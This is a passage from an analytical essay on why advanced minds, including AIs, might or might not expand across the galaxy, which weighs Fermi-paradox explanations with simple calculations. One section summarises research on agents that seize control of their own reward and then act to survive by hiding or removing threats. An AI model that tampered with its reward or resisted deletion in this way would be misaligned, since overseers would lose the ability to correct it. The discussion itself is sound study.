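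This result depends on how many acts each mind has. If each had ten instead of three, the minimum would allow up to about a 96 per cent chance that nobody launched. The result also requires the minds' goals to be independent. Twenty minds that evolved under similar pressures, or inherited their goals from the same makers, might all launch or all stay at home.

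## Goals and costs that would keep a mind at home

To explain why we see no aliens, people have suggested many things that might stop advanced civilisations from spreading. Some of these would keep a mind at home, while others would only make its expansion slower, later or harder to see. The economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues call aliens "loud" if they expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy, and "quiet" if they fail to do at least one of these things (Centauri Dreams, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, 2022). A quiet civilisation may never have left its planet, but it may also have settled a thousand stars slowly, or settled them and died out.

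### Having enough already

A mind with a bounded goal may have little left to gain from other stars. Suppose that a homebody rates the state of its home region on a scale from 0 to 100, and that its rating depends on R, the resources it controls, measured in stars:

100 × R / (R + 0.01)

With only its own star, the homebody's rating is 99.01. A second star would raise this to 99.50, and a whole galaxy would bring it very close to 100. Suppose that launching a self-replicating probe lowers this rating by a fixed amount, because the launch disturbs the home region or might go wrong. If that amount is 0.5, the homebody won't launch for one extra star, which adds only 0.49, but it will launch for two extra stars. If the amount is 1, it won't launch for any number of stars, because the whole galaxy would add only 0.99.

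A mind with a bounded goal stays at home if the most it could still gain is less than the cost of a launch. Bostrom's points about extra checks and defences imply that there may always be a little left to gain. He also expects the cost to be very small, so either amount could be larger. This reason for staying at home can apply to the homebody and the paperclip maker, but not to the pi calculator.

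Vallstrom thinks that diminishing returns might explain why nobody has filled a galaxy. He cites findings that human well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount. He expects old societies and advanced AIs to be cooperative, and thinks they would therefore need a good reason to do anything with as much impact as settling a galaxy, which they may lack if returns diminish.

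But a logarithm never levels off. If a mind values R stars at ln R, a second star adds 0.69 and a galaxy of 200 billion stars adds 26. If launching a probe subtracted 1 from that value, the mind wouldn't launch one to get a single star, but it would launch one that could go on to claim the galaxy. Diminishing returns of this kind stop expansion only if each new star also subtracts some value. If each subtracted 0.001, the mind would stop at about 1,000 stars, since the next one would add less than that. Cooperation might be a reason to count such a loss where there are inhabitants to disturb, but it is harder to see why it would be at an empty star.

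Vallstrom makes the stronger point that each extra colony adds less safety than the last. If n independent colonies each have a probability p of securing some outcome, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. When p is 0.9, one colony gives a 90 per cent chance, two give 99 per cent and three give 99.9 per cent. A mind that expanded only to survive could therefore stop after a handful of stars, provided no single disaster could reach them all.

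### Growth that cannot last

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue that we see no galactic civilisations because rapid growth is unsustainable. The Earth has a finite mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate, so people cannot keep using more of its resources at an exponential rate. Populations that tried have often run short and collapsed, and the paper gives Easter Island as an example. Other populations, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, are just as intelligent but have grown slowly or not at all. If aliens face similar limits, those that grow fast will collapse, and those that last will grow too slowly to have reached us.

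Exponential growth can't continue for long, even in space. The astronomer Michael Hart counted about 100 stars within 20 light years of the Sun. Suppose stars are equally common everywhere, and a civilisation uses all the energy of one star and wants 1 per cent more each year. Even if it expanded at the speed of light, its demand would exceed the output of every star within reach after about 1,800 years.

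However, a civilisation doesn't need exponential growth to fill a galaxy. Haqq-Misra and Baum quote a passage from Hart as an example of exponential growth, but the frontier it describes advances at a constant tenth of the speed of light. The territory behind such a frontier does not grow exponentially, and neither does Bostrom's expanding sphere. Vallstrom makes the same point about colonies in general. Each takes up space, so there would be no room for most of the descendants of exponential growth.

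Even slow growth can fill a galaxy. Haqq-Misra and Baum cite estimates that this would take 1 million to 100 million years, and the galaxy's thin disc is about 10 billion years old. A civilisation that took 50 times longer than the highest estimate would still finish in 5 billion years, half the disc's age. To cover 100,000 light years in that time, its frontier would have to advance at an average of only about 6 kilometres per second, including pauses. A society that wanted to live sustainably might well expand at that speed or faster. To stay at home, it would have to stop growing or grow only in ways that needed no more territory.

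Collapse would also have to happen separately in each colony, because a disaster that ruined one planet would not reach a colony around another star. This could happen if all the colonies shared the cause. IFLScience's *A New Slightly More Comforting Explanation for the Absence of Aliens* reports such a proposal from Wong and Bartlett. They expect a planetary civilisation to become like one enormous city, and the energy use of cities rises faster than their size. New inventions or territory can postpone the crisis, but eventually the city grows too fast for innovation to keep up.

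Vallstrom doubts that unsustainable growth does much to explain the missing aliens. Overuse of resources is a failure to cooperate, and he expects evolution to favour those who solve such problems. He even says that if we can foresee a risk and reduce it, that is evidence that the risk does not explain their absence. This seems too optimistic, because people often foresee a danger and still fail to avoid it.

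The argument applies best to societies whose members reproduce and compete for resources. A singleton like the pi calculator has no population to feed, and could add computers exactly as fast as it found energy to run them. The argument also has little bearing on exploration. Haqq-Misra and Baum themselves think that a slow-growing civilisation could send out small, long-lived probes, and that a probe a few metres across could be in the solar system unnoticed.

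### Turning inward

The futurist John Smart proposes that advanced minds lose interest in outer space because they find something better on very small scales. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he compares the universe to a developing organism. Much about an organism's growth is unpredictable, yet identical twins end up very similar because a few processes reliably lead to the same result. Smart thinks one such process guides every advanced civilisation into "inner space". *The “Transcension Hypothesis” and the “Fermi Paradox”* (Messerly, 2016) describes this as a progression to ever denser, smaller and more efficient forms of computing, which ends in something like a black hole. In *The Goodness of the Universe* (Centauri Dreams, 2021), Smart adds that civilisations in this state might be able to connect with one another instantly.

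Some minds have a good reason to stay compact. A signal needs at least a third of a nanosecond to cross a computer 10 centimetres wide, but more than four years to reach the nearest star. If every part of a mind needs the others' results before taking its next step, spreading out will make the mind extremely slow.

A mind whose work divides easily has no such problem. For instance, separate machines could calculate separate stretches of the digits of pi. Better miniaturisation would give the pi calculator more reason to expand, because each asteroid it collected could be turned into a more powerful computer. A compact mind that wanted a little more matter or energy could send a probe to bring some back without moving its own thinking.

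Smart has very little evidence for his claim that this happens to all civilisations. We know that identical twins grow up alike because we have seen many pairs of them, but nobody has watched even one civilisation complete its development. Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020) quotes him as saying that civilisations that resist the process would be "developmental failures", and statistically very rare, but he has no sample from which to estimate how rare.

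### Taking control of the reward

Another kind of mind might turn inward because its goal concerns only what it perceives. Many AI systems learn from a reward signal, a number that measures how well the system is doing. A capable enough system might find a way to set its own reward.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this with an imaginary device that they call a delusion box. It sits between the agent and the world, and the agent can program it to replace whatever the world sends with something else. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1, that the agent thinks there is a probability P that it has a working box, and that with such a box available but unused it would earn an average reward of r. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P, since a working box can always show a 1. Not using it gives at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the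 agent assumes perfect rewards in a world without a box. It will therefore use the box once

P > 1 / (2 − r)

The agent needs to be about 67 per cent sure that the box works if r is 0.5, and about 91 per cent sure if r is 0.9.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would also use the box. One has a goal defined by what it observes, so it can show itself the right observations. The other wants to predict its observations correctly, so it can make them very predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid relying on the box and keep observing the outside world, because it learns nothing from signals it wrote itself.

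An agent with a constant reward of 1 has no obvious reason to expand into space, but it could lose that reward if something destroyed or altered the agent. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's program. They argue that in a simple case, where the only alternative is a program that always receives a reward of 0, the best policy for the reward-seeker is the same as for an agent that wants only to survive. The reward-seeker might hide, remove threats or negotiate with them, which they suggest as ways for the goal-seeker to find a safe place to use its box.

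This desire for security may lead to less expansion than it seems. The survival agent wants to keep its own program running, so a copy at another star is a backup only if it counts the copy's survival as its own. It may prefer thicker walls and spare parts. It also counts only a fixed number of future steps, so a probe whose journey takes longer than that cannot help it. Ring and Orseau show that a survival agent may also become very cautious. If it comes to think that some action is likely enough to delete its program, even briefly, it will never try that action again, so it will never find out whether the danger has passed. Still, if it cares about the next ten billion years, it will eventually have to do something about its dying star.

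Despite their algebra, Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than proofs, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard remarks in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that the proofs are not complete. Hibbard also describes agents that the box would not tempt. An agent that calculates utility from its model of the world, instead of directly from what it observes, gains nothing from false observations because it knows that the box has not changed the world. A paperclip maker that wants 32 paperclips to exist would therefore not settle for the illusion of them, though one that wants only to see 32 paperclips might. Such an agent needs an accurate model, but Hibbard replies in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent without one has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

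### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that advanced civilisations may be asleep. They call this aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer. Their argument starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information uses at least

k × T × ln 2

joules of energy, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is a constant of nature. A computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, so that it could always retrace its steps, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors.

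Across most of space, the coldest surroundings are the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. As the universe expands, this temperature will fall for about 1.4 trillion years, to roughly 3 × 10<sup>−30</sup> degrees. One joule of energy would then be enough to erase about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits as it is today. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the Earth's mass-energy, used then, would power more computation than all the mass in the observable universe would now. They expect real machines to gain less, because below about 10<sup>−8</sup> degrees further cooling stops reducing errors. Waiting only until space cools to that temperature would still multiply the number of erasures by about 300 million.

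Under the aestivation theory, a civilisation would still leave home. Sandberg and colleagues expect it to collect resources first, because the universe's expansion is carrying most galaxies out of reach, and then to sleep while machines guard them. Sleeping would delay the use of the resources and hide the civilisation. They also argue that even an impatient mind could wait. If it runs on a computer, it can pause itself, so that a trillion years feel like an instant.

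Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, think that the physics is wrong. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, from the computer's memory to somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the disorder has to go into the background radiation, and if so, it does pay to wait until the radiation is cold. But the present universe is full of other places to put it. Suppose that a civilisation has a hot object and a cold one. An engine running on the flow of heat between them can pump disorder out of the memory and into the cold object, and can keep doing so until the two are at the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

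(S<sub>max</sub> − S) / ln 2

where S is the entropy of the two objects at the start and S<sub>max</sub> is the most they could have with the same total energy, both in units of k. The temperature of the sky does not appear in this formula, so nothing is gained by waiting.

On this view, a civilisation has no reason to sleep until it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference. Bennett and colleagues add that the cooling of the universe is a reason to expand. Even inert matter could hold today's radiation, which will become useful as warm and cold reservoirs once the rest of space has cooled. They admit that their model leaves out much of what happens in an expanding universe, which might overturn both sides' conclusions. But their objection to waiting now seems right, because stars and planets are not yet at one temperature.

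Both sides therefore expect a mind to expand if it wants as much computation as possible. Only a mind with a bounded goal might wait at home. Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that such a mind could eventually do all it wanted with local material, but they call waiting risky because more expansive civilisations may be around. If Bennett and colleagues are right, the mind would also gain much less by waiting.

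### Colonies that become rivals

A mind might want the resources of other stars but fear whoever it sends to collect them. Hanson describes this problem in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Colonies that make their own decisions may let their populations explode, drift towards different values, or compete with industries at home, so a central government would want to ban colonies or supervise them closely. But close supervision is impractical over such distances, because a colony at the nearest star would wait at least eight and a half years for an answer to any question, and one on the far side of the galaxy could wait more than 100,000 years.

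How much the risk of rebellion matters to a mind depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose a homebody values its present situation at 100. It expects loyal colonies to raise this to 110 and rebellious ones to reduce it to 0 by destroying everything it cares about. If the chance of rebellion is q, launching colonies has an expected value of 110 × (1 − q), so the homebody should launch them only if q is below about 9 per cent. A pi calculator that valued stars in proportion to their number could gain a galaxy 200 billion times as valuable as its home, so it should launch even if rebellion were almost certain. Fear of rivals is therefore most likely to keep a mind at home if its goal is bounded, and hardly restrains a mind that always wants more.

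A mind may also be able to prevent the rebellion. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that decisions made before launch could bind colonies even after they lose contact, especially if the arrangements enforce themselves. For example, a mind could give its probes goals that they would want to preserve, along with several copies of those goals that they could compare to detect errors. It could also send machines that only mine and build and cannot form their own plans. But the less a probe can decide for itself, the worse it will cope with a place its makers have never seen.

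Distance protects the home world as well, because an attacker has to carry its weapons between the stars, while the defender already has a whole system's worth of material. Sandberg and colleagues note that the expansion of the universe will eventually put uncrossable gaps between clusters of galaxies, and that a civilisation afraid of invasion might welcome them. Colonies beyond such a gap could never come back to attack, but they could never send anything home either. Only a mind that cared what happened there for its own sake would have reason to found them. A mind that valued only knowledge the whole civilisation could share would have little reason to go much beyond its own supercluster, the large group of galaxies around it, though that would still include a great many stars.

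### Leaving the probe uninvented

Fear of rivals could also stop a mind before it learned how to build a probe. In a footnote, Bostrom lists reasons why a singleton might choose not to develop a technology. Some are that the technology wouldn't be useful enough to justify the effort, as with the paperclip maker's lack of interest in advanced manufacturing. The others could stop even a mind that would find the technology very useful.

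A mind might stay at home because one of its final values rules out a particular line of research. If it regarded self-replicating machines as an abomination, for example, it would not invent them. This is the most complete of all the reasons to stay at home, because it doesn't depend on how much the mind could gain by expanding. But it applies only to minds that have such a value, and nothing suggests that most would. It might also leave open other means of expansion, such as a ship that carried everything it needed.

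Another reason to stay home is doubt about the singleton's own stability. Bostrom's example is a world government that avoids technologies that would make rebellion easier or do more damage if the government fell apart. A self-replicating probe could do both, since a small group of rebels who stole one could use it to build an industry around another star. This reason applies more to unions of many members than to a single mind with settled goals. The doubt may also fade if the government becomes more secure, in which case it would only delay expansion.

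Bostrom also mentions binding commitments. Suppose two powers agree to merge into a singleton, but each fears that the other's faction will secretly claim the nearest stars. They might build into the new government a ban on probes that it could not lift, even if everyone later wanted to. Such a ban could keep a civilisation at home for as long as the government lasted, whatever its members' final goals. But the two powers could instead agree to share the stars, and would have good reason to if both wanted more resources.

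## How selection and rivalry favour minds that spread

One mind that spreads can fill a galaxy even if every other mind in it stays at home, so the exception may matter more than the typical case. If N independent civilisations each have a probability p of expanding, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

Suppose p, the chance that any one civilisation expands, is 0.01. With ten civilisations, the chance that at least one expands is 9.6 per cent. With 69 it is about 50 per cent, and with 1,000 it is over 99.99 per cent.

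The formula works only if the civilisations are independent. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a single fact, such as interstellar travel being impossible, stops all of them. The chance that anyone expands is then half what the formula gives, and it cannot exceed 50 per cent however many civilisations there are. But a shared reason has to be almost absolute to have this effect. If the fact only lowered p from 0.01 to 0.0001, the overall chance would be about 55 per cent with 1,000 civilisations, and over 99.99 per cent with 100,000.

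### One exception is enough

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, used this reasoning against explanations that appeal to what aliens want. Such an explanation has to hold for every civilisation, at every stage of its history after it becomes capable of space travel. Hart considered the suggestion that advanced civilisations prefer spiritual contemplation to space travel. He replied that this might explain why the inhabitants of a planet near Vega did not come here in 600,000 BC, but by 599,000 BC they might have become less spiritual and more interested in travel. Even if they never changed, their habits would not explain why nobody came from Sirius or Altair.

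Expansion has more chances to begin over a longer time, just as it does among more civilisations. A single civilisation with a 0.1 per cent chance of starting to expand in any given thousand years has about a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a million. Hart calculated that colonists moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if they paused after each voyage for as long as it had taken.

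Different civilisations might stay at home for different reasons. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022) describes a proposal by Dobler in which several explanations together cover every type of civilisation. This is more plausible than one explanation for all, but the explanations still have to leave no civilisation out. Three independent reasons that each stopped 90 per cent of civilisations would leave one in 1,000 free to expand. Among 1,000 civilisations, the chance that at least one would be free to expand is about 63 per cent.

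Hart's colonists had to keep choosing to go further. Tipler (1980) removed most of those choices by proposing self-replicating probes. In a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), he says that once one probe has copied itself in another system, the probes spread through the rest of the galaxy "with no further expense to the original species". He thought this would take less than 300 million years. He also assumed that any species able to send messages between the stars would have advanced computers and eventually build a machine of human-level intelligence that could copy itself.

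The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman replied in 1983 with *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. According to Universe Today's *David Kipping has a new take on the existence of advanced life*, they disputed Hart's and Tipler's rates of spread and the assumptions that civilisations would pursue unlimited expansion and that their colonies would last for millions of years. They also proposed that civilisations that settle disputes by violence soon destroy themselves once they have powerful enough weapons, so the survivors are those that have learned to respect others. The societies that last long enough to settle the galaxy would therefore be those "least likely to engage in aggressive galactic imperialism".

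A filter like this could defeat the one-exception argument if it worked nearly every time. Sagan and Newman recognised that peacefulness would have to extend "with very high precision" to every state and every individual. Even a peaceful civilisation could still settle empty star systems, since doing so requires no aggression. A civilisation might also end its wars because one power conquered all the others, and that power could remain as aggressive as before.

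The forum post *Fermi Paradox paper touching on FAI* summarises a separate argument by Sagan and Newman that a wise civilisation would never build probes, because a copying error might produce some that attacked their makers or multiplied without limit. But this caution would also have to be universal. If probes really are this dangerous, one careless species could fill the galaxy with runaway ones. Engineers might also make probes safer. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* describes a counter, modelled on the one that limits how often living cells divide, that would wreck a probe's memory after a set number of copies. It also gives an estimate that 24 generations of copying could settle the galaxy, so such a limit need not keep probes from reaching every star.

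The physicist Geoffrey Landis argued in 1993 that there would be no "uniformity of motive" among aliens, as *Why don't we see robotic civilizations rapidly expanding across the universe?* recounts. Some would venture out and others would stay at home. The same is presumably true of the members of one civilisation, though much of this debate treats a civilisation as if it had a single motive. If a probe takes few resources, a company or a religious sect might launch one even if everyone else preferred contemplation. N would then be the number of groups, and a single planet could have thousands. But these groups would share laws and customs, so they would be far from independent, and one effective government could stop them all.

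Mixed motives can also slow expansion after it begins, since settlers may not want to go further. In Landis's model, civilisations colonise clusters of stars, leaving gaps between them where nobody wants to move on. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, objects that such models do not apply to self-replicating probes, which would methodically explore every system. This seems right as long as the probes keep following their original instructions.

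### The fastest colonists

Even if most settlers lose interest in expanding, the minority that keeps moving may end up as the only settlers at the frontier. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out what such a minority would be like. In his model, colonists launch "seeds" that land at stars, build up resources and launch seeds of their own. He assumes that colonies have different values, or can develop them, and that each colony makes its own decisions. An unoccupied star goes to whoever arrives first, because nobody could enforce a claim from a distance.

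If a colony waits s years before launching, and its seeds fly x light years at speed v, then the frontier advances at an average speed of

x / (s + x/v)

leaving out the time needed to slow down and land. Suppose that all seeds fly 10 light years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years, and that one in 50 survives the trip. Patient colonists wait 80 years and launch 5,000 seeds, so each of their colonies founds 100 more. Hasty colonists wait 20 years and launch only 50, so each of theirs founds just one. The patient colonists soon become far more numerous, but their frontier advances only 10 light years in a century, while the hasty frontier advances 25. After 10,000 years, the hasty colonists are 1,500 light years ahead, provided bad luck has not wiped them out. What the founders of either group wanted makes no difference.

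These numbers are only an illustration, but they are consistent with Hanson's first result, that at a stable frontier an average of one seed from each colony survives to found another. If more than one survived, some colonists could leave a little sooner, still keep up their numbers and pull ahead of the rest. They would then be the frontier and face the same pressure.

Selection also favours tough seeds. Hanson finds that if the risk of destruction is the same for every light year travelled, a trillion ordinary seeds do only as well as a million that are twice as good at surviving the journey. Under the same constant risk, selection favours frontier colonists who wait to launch until their colony's growth has begun to slow, because before then a short delay produces many more seeds. Hanson suggests that this may also apply to the first departure from a home planet, if the earliest colonists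 already behave in the way selection favours.

Hanson's model does not explain why a mind would expand in the first place, because selection cannot act on colonists until some have left home. But combined with the one-exception argument, it makes a strong case for expansion. A few colonists are enough to start the process, and selection will make their successors more inclined to expand than they were.

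The strength of the effect depends on the number of generations. Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in hops of 10 light years takes 10,000 generations, which is plenty for selection to work. *Space races* points out that settlement over long distances involves far fewer generations, so in a plan like Armstrong and Sandberg's, the last probes would probably be much like the first.

A singleton might prevent selection. If it gave all its probes the same goals and they copied those goals perfectly, selection would have no differences to act on. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson says that whether our descendants strip their surroundings as fast as possible or try to disturb them as little as possible depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

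The copying would have to be extremely accurate. Filling a galaxy of 200 billion stars takes about 200 billion copies, so an error rate of one in a million would produce about 200,000 probes with altered goals. Keeping the chance of even one such probe below 1 per cent would require an error rate of less than one in 20 trillion. Most of the altered probes would probably be broken or slow, and the others might be able to stop the rest. Still, a singleton that wanted its probes to spread slowly would have to worry about the few that now preferred to spread quickly.

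A singleton that prevents selection may still expand, as Bostrom expects, but how far and how fast will depend on its goals. At Hanson's frontier, where selection continues, expansion soon stops depending on what anyone originally wanted.

### Expanders that stop

Tipler's later paper *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) openly assumes that once an intelligent species begins to expand, it will never stop. The physicist Claudius Gros thought this assumption unjustified, since human societies have often changed their character within a few thousand years. Gros (2005), in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, therefore let civilisations switch between expanding and stagnating. If E is the number of expanding civilisations in the galaxy and S the number of stagnant ones, they change at the rates

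dE/dt = (g − e<sub>E</sub> − c<sub>E</sub>)E + c<sub>S</sub>S + b<sub>E</sub>

dS/dt = c<sub>E</sub>E − (e<sub>S</sub> + c<sub>S</sub>)S + b<sub>S</sub>

Here g is the rate at which an expanding civilisation founds colonies, which Gros counts as separate civilisations. The two rates marked e are for dying out, and those marked b are for new civilisations arising independently. Expanders lose interest at the rate c<sub>E</sub>, and stagnant civilisations start expanding at the rate c<sub>S</sub>. It follows from these equations that the population settles at a steady level, instead of growing exponentially, if

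g < e<sub>E</sub> + c<sub>E</sub> × e<sub>S</sub> / (e<sub>S</sub> + c<sub>S</sub>)

The fraction at the end is the chance that a stagnant civilisation dies out before it revives. Suppose that, per thousand years, an expander founds colonies at a rate of 1, loses interest at a rate of 1 and dies out at a rate of 0.2. If stagnant civilisations never revive, the right-hand side is 1.2, which is more than g. Each expander then founds only about 0.83 colonies on average before it stops, so every wave of expansion eventually fades. But if stagnant civilisations revive at a rate of 0.5 and die out at a rate of 0.2, the right-hand side falls to about 0.49. Each civilisation then founds about two colonies on average in its lifetime, and the population grows until it runs out of room.

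Hart's remark that cultures change helps both sides, because expanding civilisations may turn to contemplation and contemplative ones may start to expand. The long-run outcome depends on which change is more common. Nobody knows any of these rates for aliens, and Gros does not try to estimate them. He claims only that the galaxy could contain a large, stable population of expanding civilisations without filling up.

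Gros allows for a few civilisations that never lose interest. As long as their colonies do not inherit this persistence, the number of colonies they establish grows only in proportion to time. A civilisation that established one every thousand years would establish 10 million in 10 billion years, or one for every 20,000 stars in the galaxy.

The outcome then depends on whether colonies resemble their founders. Suppose that colonies in one line of descent resemble their parents enough to found an average of 1.1 colonies each, while all the others found 0.83. After 100 generations, that line would have grown about 14,000-fold if it had room, and the others would almost certainly have died out. Hanson's selection acts on such differences, which average rates hide. Gros's argument is therefore most convincing for settlers whose cultures drift unpredictably, and much less convincing for self-replicating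 probes, which copy their instructions when they replicate.

### Accidents by unambitious species

A species might produce an expanding mind without wanting to expand. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, suggests that even if advanced aliens tend to be "monks who have forsaken all worldly gain", some may carelessly build an artificial superintelligence. He draws on Omohundro and Bostrom for the claim that such a machine would seek resources unless its designers carefully prevented it. The resulting accidents might be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe.

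A civilisation could also become an exception by accidentally building a machine that wants to expand. If 1 per cent of species want to expand, and 5 per cent would accidentally build such a machine, then p, the chance that a given civilisation produces an expander, rises from 0.01 to about 0.06. With ten civilisations, the chance that at least one produces an expander rises from 9.6 to about 46 per cent. Sagan and Newman expected old civilisations to be peaceful, but that would not prevent these accidents unless it also made them careful in their engineering.

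Olson's argument starts from the claim that a mind with unknown goals would probably seek resources on a vast scale, which Gallow and Thorstad deny. A badly designed machine might instead take control of its own reward and stay where it was. But Olson does not need most accidents to produce expanders. If a thousand species each built one faulty machine, it would be enough for one of those machines to expand in order to calculate pi. The better objection is that the accidents may not be independent. If superintelligence is impossible, or if the methods that every species discovers lead to machines with modest goals, none of the thousand would expand.

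### Racing for territory

A patient mind that knew it was alone could delay its first launch by a million years and lose very little of what it could eventually reach. If it expected a rival, it might lose far more by waiting. Olson calculated this loss in a model where two civilisations expand at the same speed without sharing or fighting, and each keeps the galaxies it reaches first.

Suppose a young civilisation is about to launch its probes when it sees a rival just starting to expand 3 billion light years away. By the time that light arrives, the rival's probes have already covered half the distance if they travel at half the speed of light, and 99 per cent of it if they travel at 99 per cent of light speed. Olson's formula implies that if both civilisations expand at half the speed of light, the newcomer will end up with about 35 per cent of the volume it could have had without a rival.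 At 90 per cent of light speed it gets about 6 per cent, and at 99 per cent less than 1 per cent. If both have faster probes, the newcomer can even end up with less volume in absolute terms. At 99 per cent of light speed it gets less than a tenth of what it would get at 70 per cent.

Two rivals limit the newcomer's expansion more than one does. If they appear at that same distance but 90 degrees apart in the sky, and probes can travel faster than about 76 per cent of light speed, the newcomer will run into a rival's border in every direction.

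Rivalry can also give a mind a reason to expand even if it has no use for more resources. The homebody already rates its home at 99 out of 100. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival will one day arrive and destroy everything, and outposts around other stars would reduce this to 1 per cent, building them is worth about 4 points. That could easily justify a launch even if the extra resources would not. But if visible outposts attracted a rival that would otherwise never have noticed the homebody, they would make it less safe, and it might do better to hide.

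Even in a race, it can be better to wait before launching. A probe sent today at a tenth of the speed of light would take 10,000 years to reach a star 1,000 light years away. If another thousand years of research produced a probe five times as fast, it would arrive 3,000 years from now, 7,000 years before the first probe. A mind that wants to arrive before a rival therefore has to guess how quickly both sides' technology will improve.

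A mind also has to guess what its rival will do. Suppose that two minds can either race for the territory between them or take their time. If both take their time, each ends up with resources worth 10. If both race, they use up much of what they are competing for, and each ends up with 6. A mind that races alone gets 9 and leaves the other with nothing. Each would prefer to take its time only if it was more than about 86 per cent sure that the other would too. If racing alone brought 12 instead of 9, each would race whatever it expected of the other. This modest change in the stakes, which neither mind could measure well, would be enough to make a race certain.

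Real rivals would know even less, since neither might be sure that the other existed, let alone what it wanted. Bostrom makes his caveat about rivals because of this uncertainty, and he adds a further complication. A superintelligence might think it quite likely that it was living in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence. Its reasons for acting would then depend on what sort of simulation it thought it was in, and it might leave alone a galaxy that it could easily have taken.

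## Whether every mind would want to explore

A mind that leaves a galaxy alone may still want to know what is in it. The general argument for exploring rests on a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. It states that information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that will use it well, provided that getting it takes no time, effort or resources. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages he never published.

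### What it is worth to look first

Suppose a mind wants to mine one of two planets. It has already surveyed the first, which will certainly yield 60. The second is equally likely to yield 100 or nothing, so it is worth 50 on average. Without further information, the mind mines the first and gets 60. If it could find out what the second planet holds before choosing, it would get 100 half the time and fall back on 60 the other half, for an average of 80. The value of information is the difference between 80 and 60, which is 20.

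| Chance that the second planet yields 100 | Best expected payoff without looking | Expected payoff after looking | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| 50% | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 60% | 60 | 84 | 24 |
| 95% | 95 | 98 | 3 |

If sending a probe to the second planet reduces the payoff by 5, the mind should send one when the chance that this planet is the better one is between 12.5 and about 92 per cent. That includes even odds but not 5 per cent. The probe is most useful at 60 per cent, because the two planets then have the same expected payoff.

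Good's proof compares two ways of combining the same numbers. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act and take its average result over everything it might have found out. An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each possible finding, and its expected payoff is the average of those best results. In symbols,

Σ P(e) × max<sub>A</sub> U(A, e) ≥ max<sub>A</sub> Σ P(e) × U(A, e)

where e runs over the possible findings, A over the available acts, and U(A, e) is the expected utility of A given that finding. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that looks first could always choose the same act whatever it found. This is also why, as Tarsney holds, free information can only add to an agent's options. Skyrms adds that the two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever the finding, or if the agent already knows what it will find.

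### Information that is not worth having

Only a mind like the scholar values a fact that could never affect its decisions. Evidence can change a mind's beliefs considerably and still not affect what it does. Suppose the chance that a second planet is rich is 5 per cent, and a telescope that is right 80 per cent of the time indicates that it is rich. The chance more than triples, to about 17 per cent, but the mind should still mine the first planet. It would do the same after an unfavourable result, so it gains nothing by using the telescope.

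Most facts about distant worlds would not help most of the example minds achieve their goals. The pi calculator would want to know where to find matter for its computers, but the history of an alien sea would not help it calculate. The paperclip maker already has the 32 paperclips it wants. The homebody has a better reason to look outwards, because something out there might threaten its home.

Learning also takes time, effort and storage. Bostrom notes that an agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge of its own, and that some agents may do better with less intelligence. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs much. A mind that had settled down with everything it wanted might similarly dismantle its telescopes because it had little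 use for more knowledge.

Good's theorem can also fail when looking changes what there is to find. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which leaves it useless. Similarly, a probe that carried microbes to a lifeless ocean could spoil its own search for life. The theorem also assumes that the agent trusts itself to draw the right conclusions and act on them.

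Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She would enjoy the novel more, unless she first read a summary that named the murderer, so she is better off choosing without the summary. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, sets out the view that such cases are not real exceptions to the theorem, because learning has a hidden downside in them. That seems true of the novel, where the downside is lost suspense. This view is consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't support the prediction that every mind will explore, since learning might have many such downsides for a given mind.

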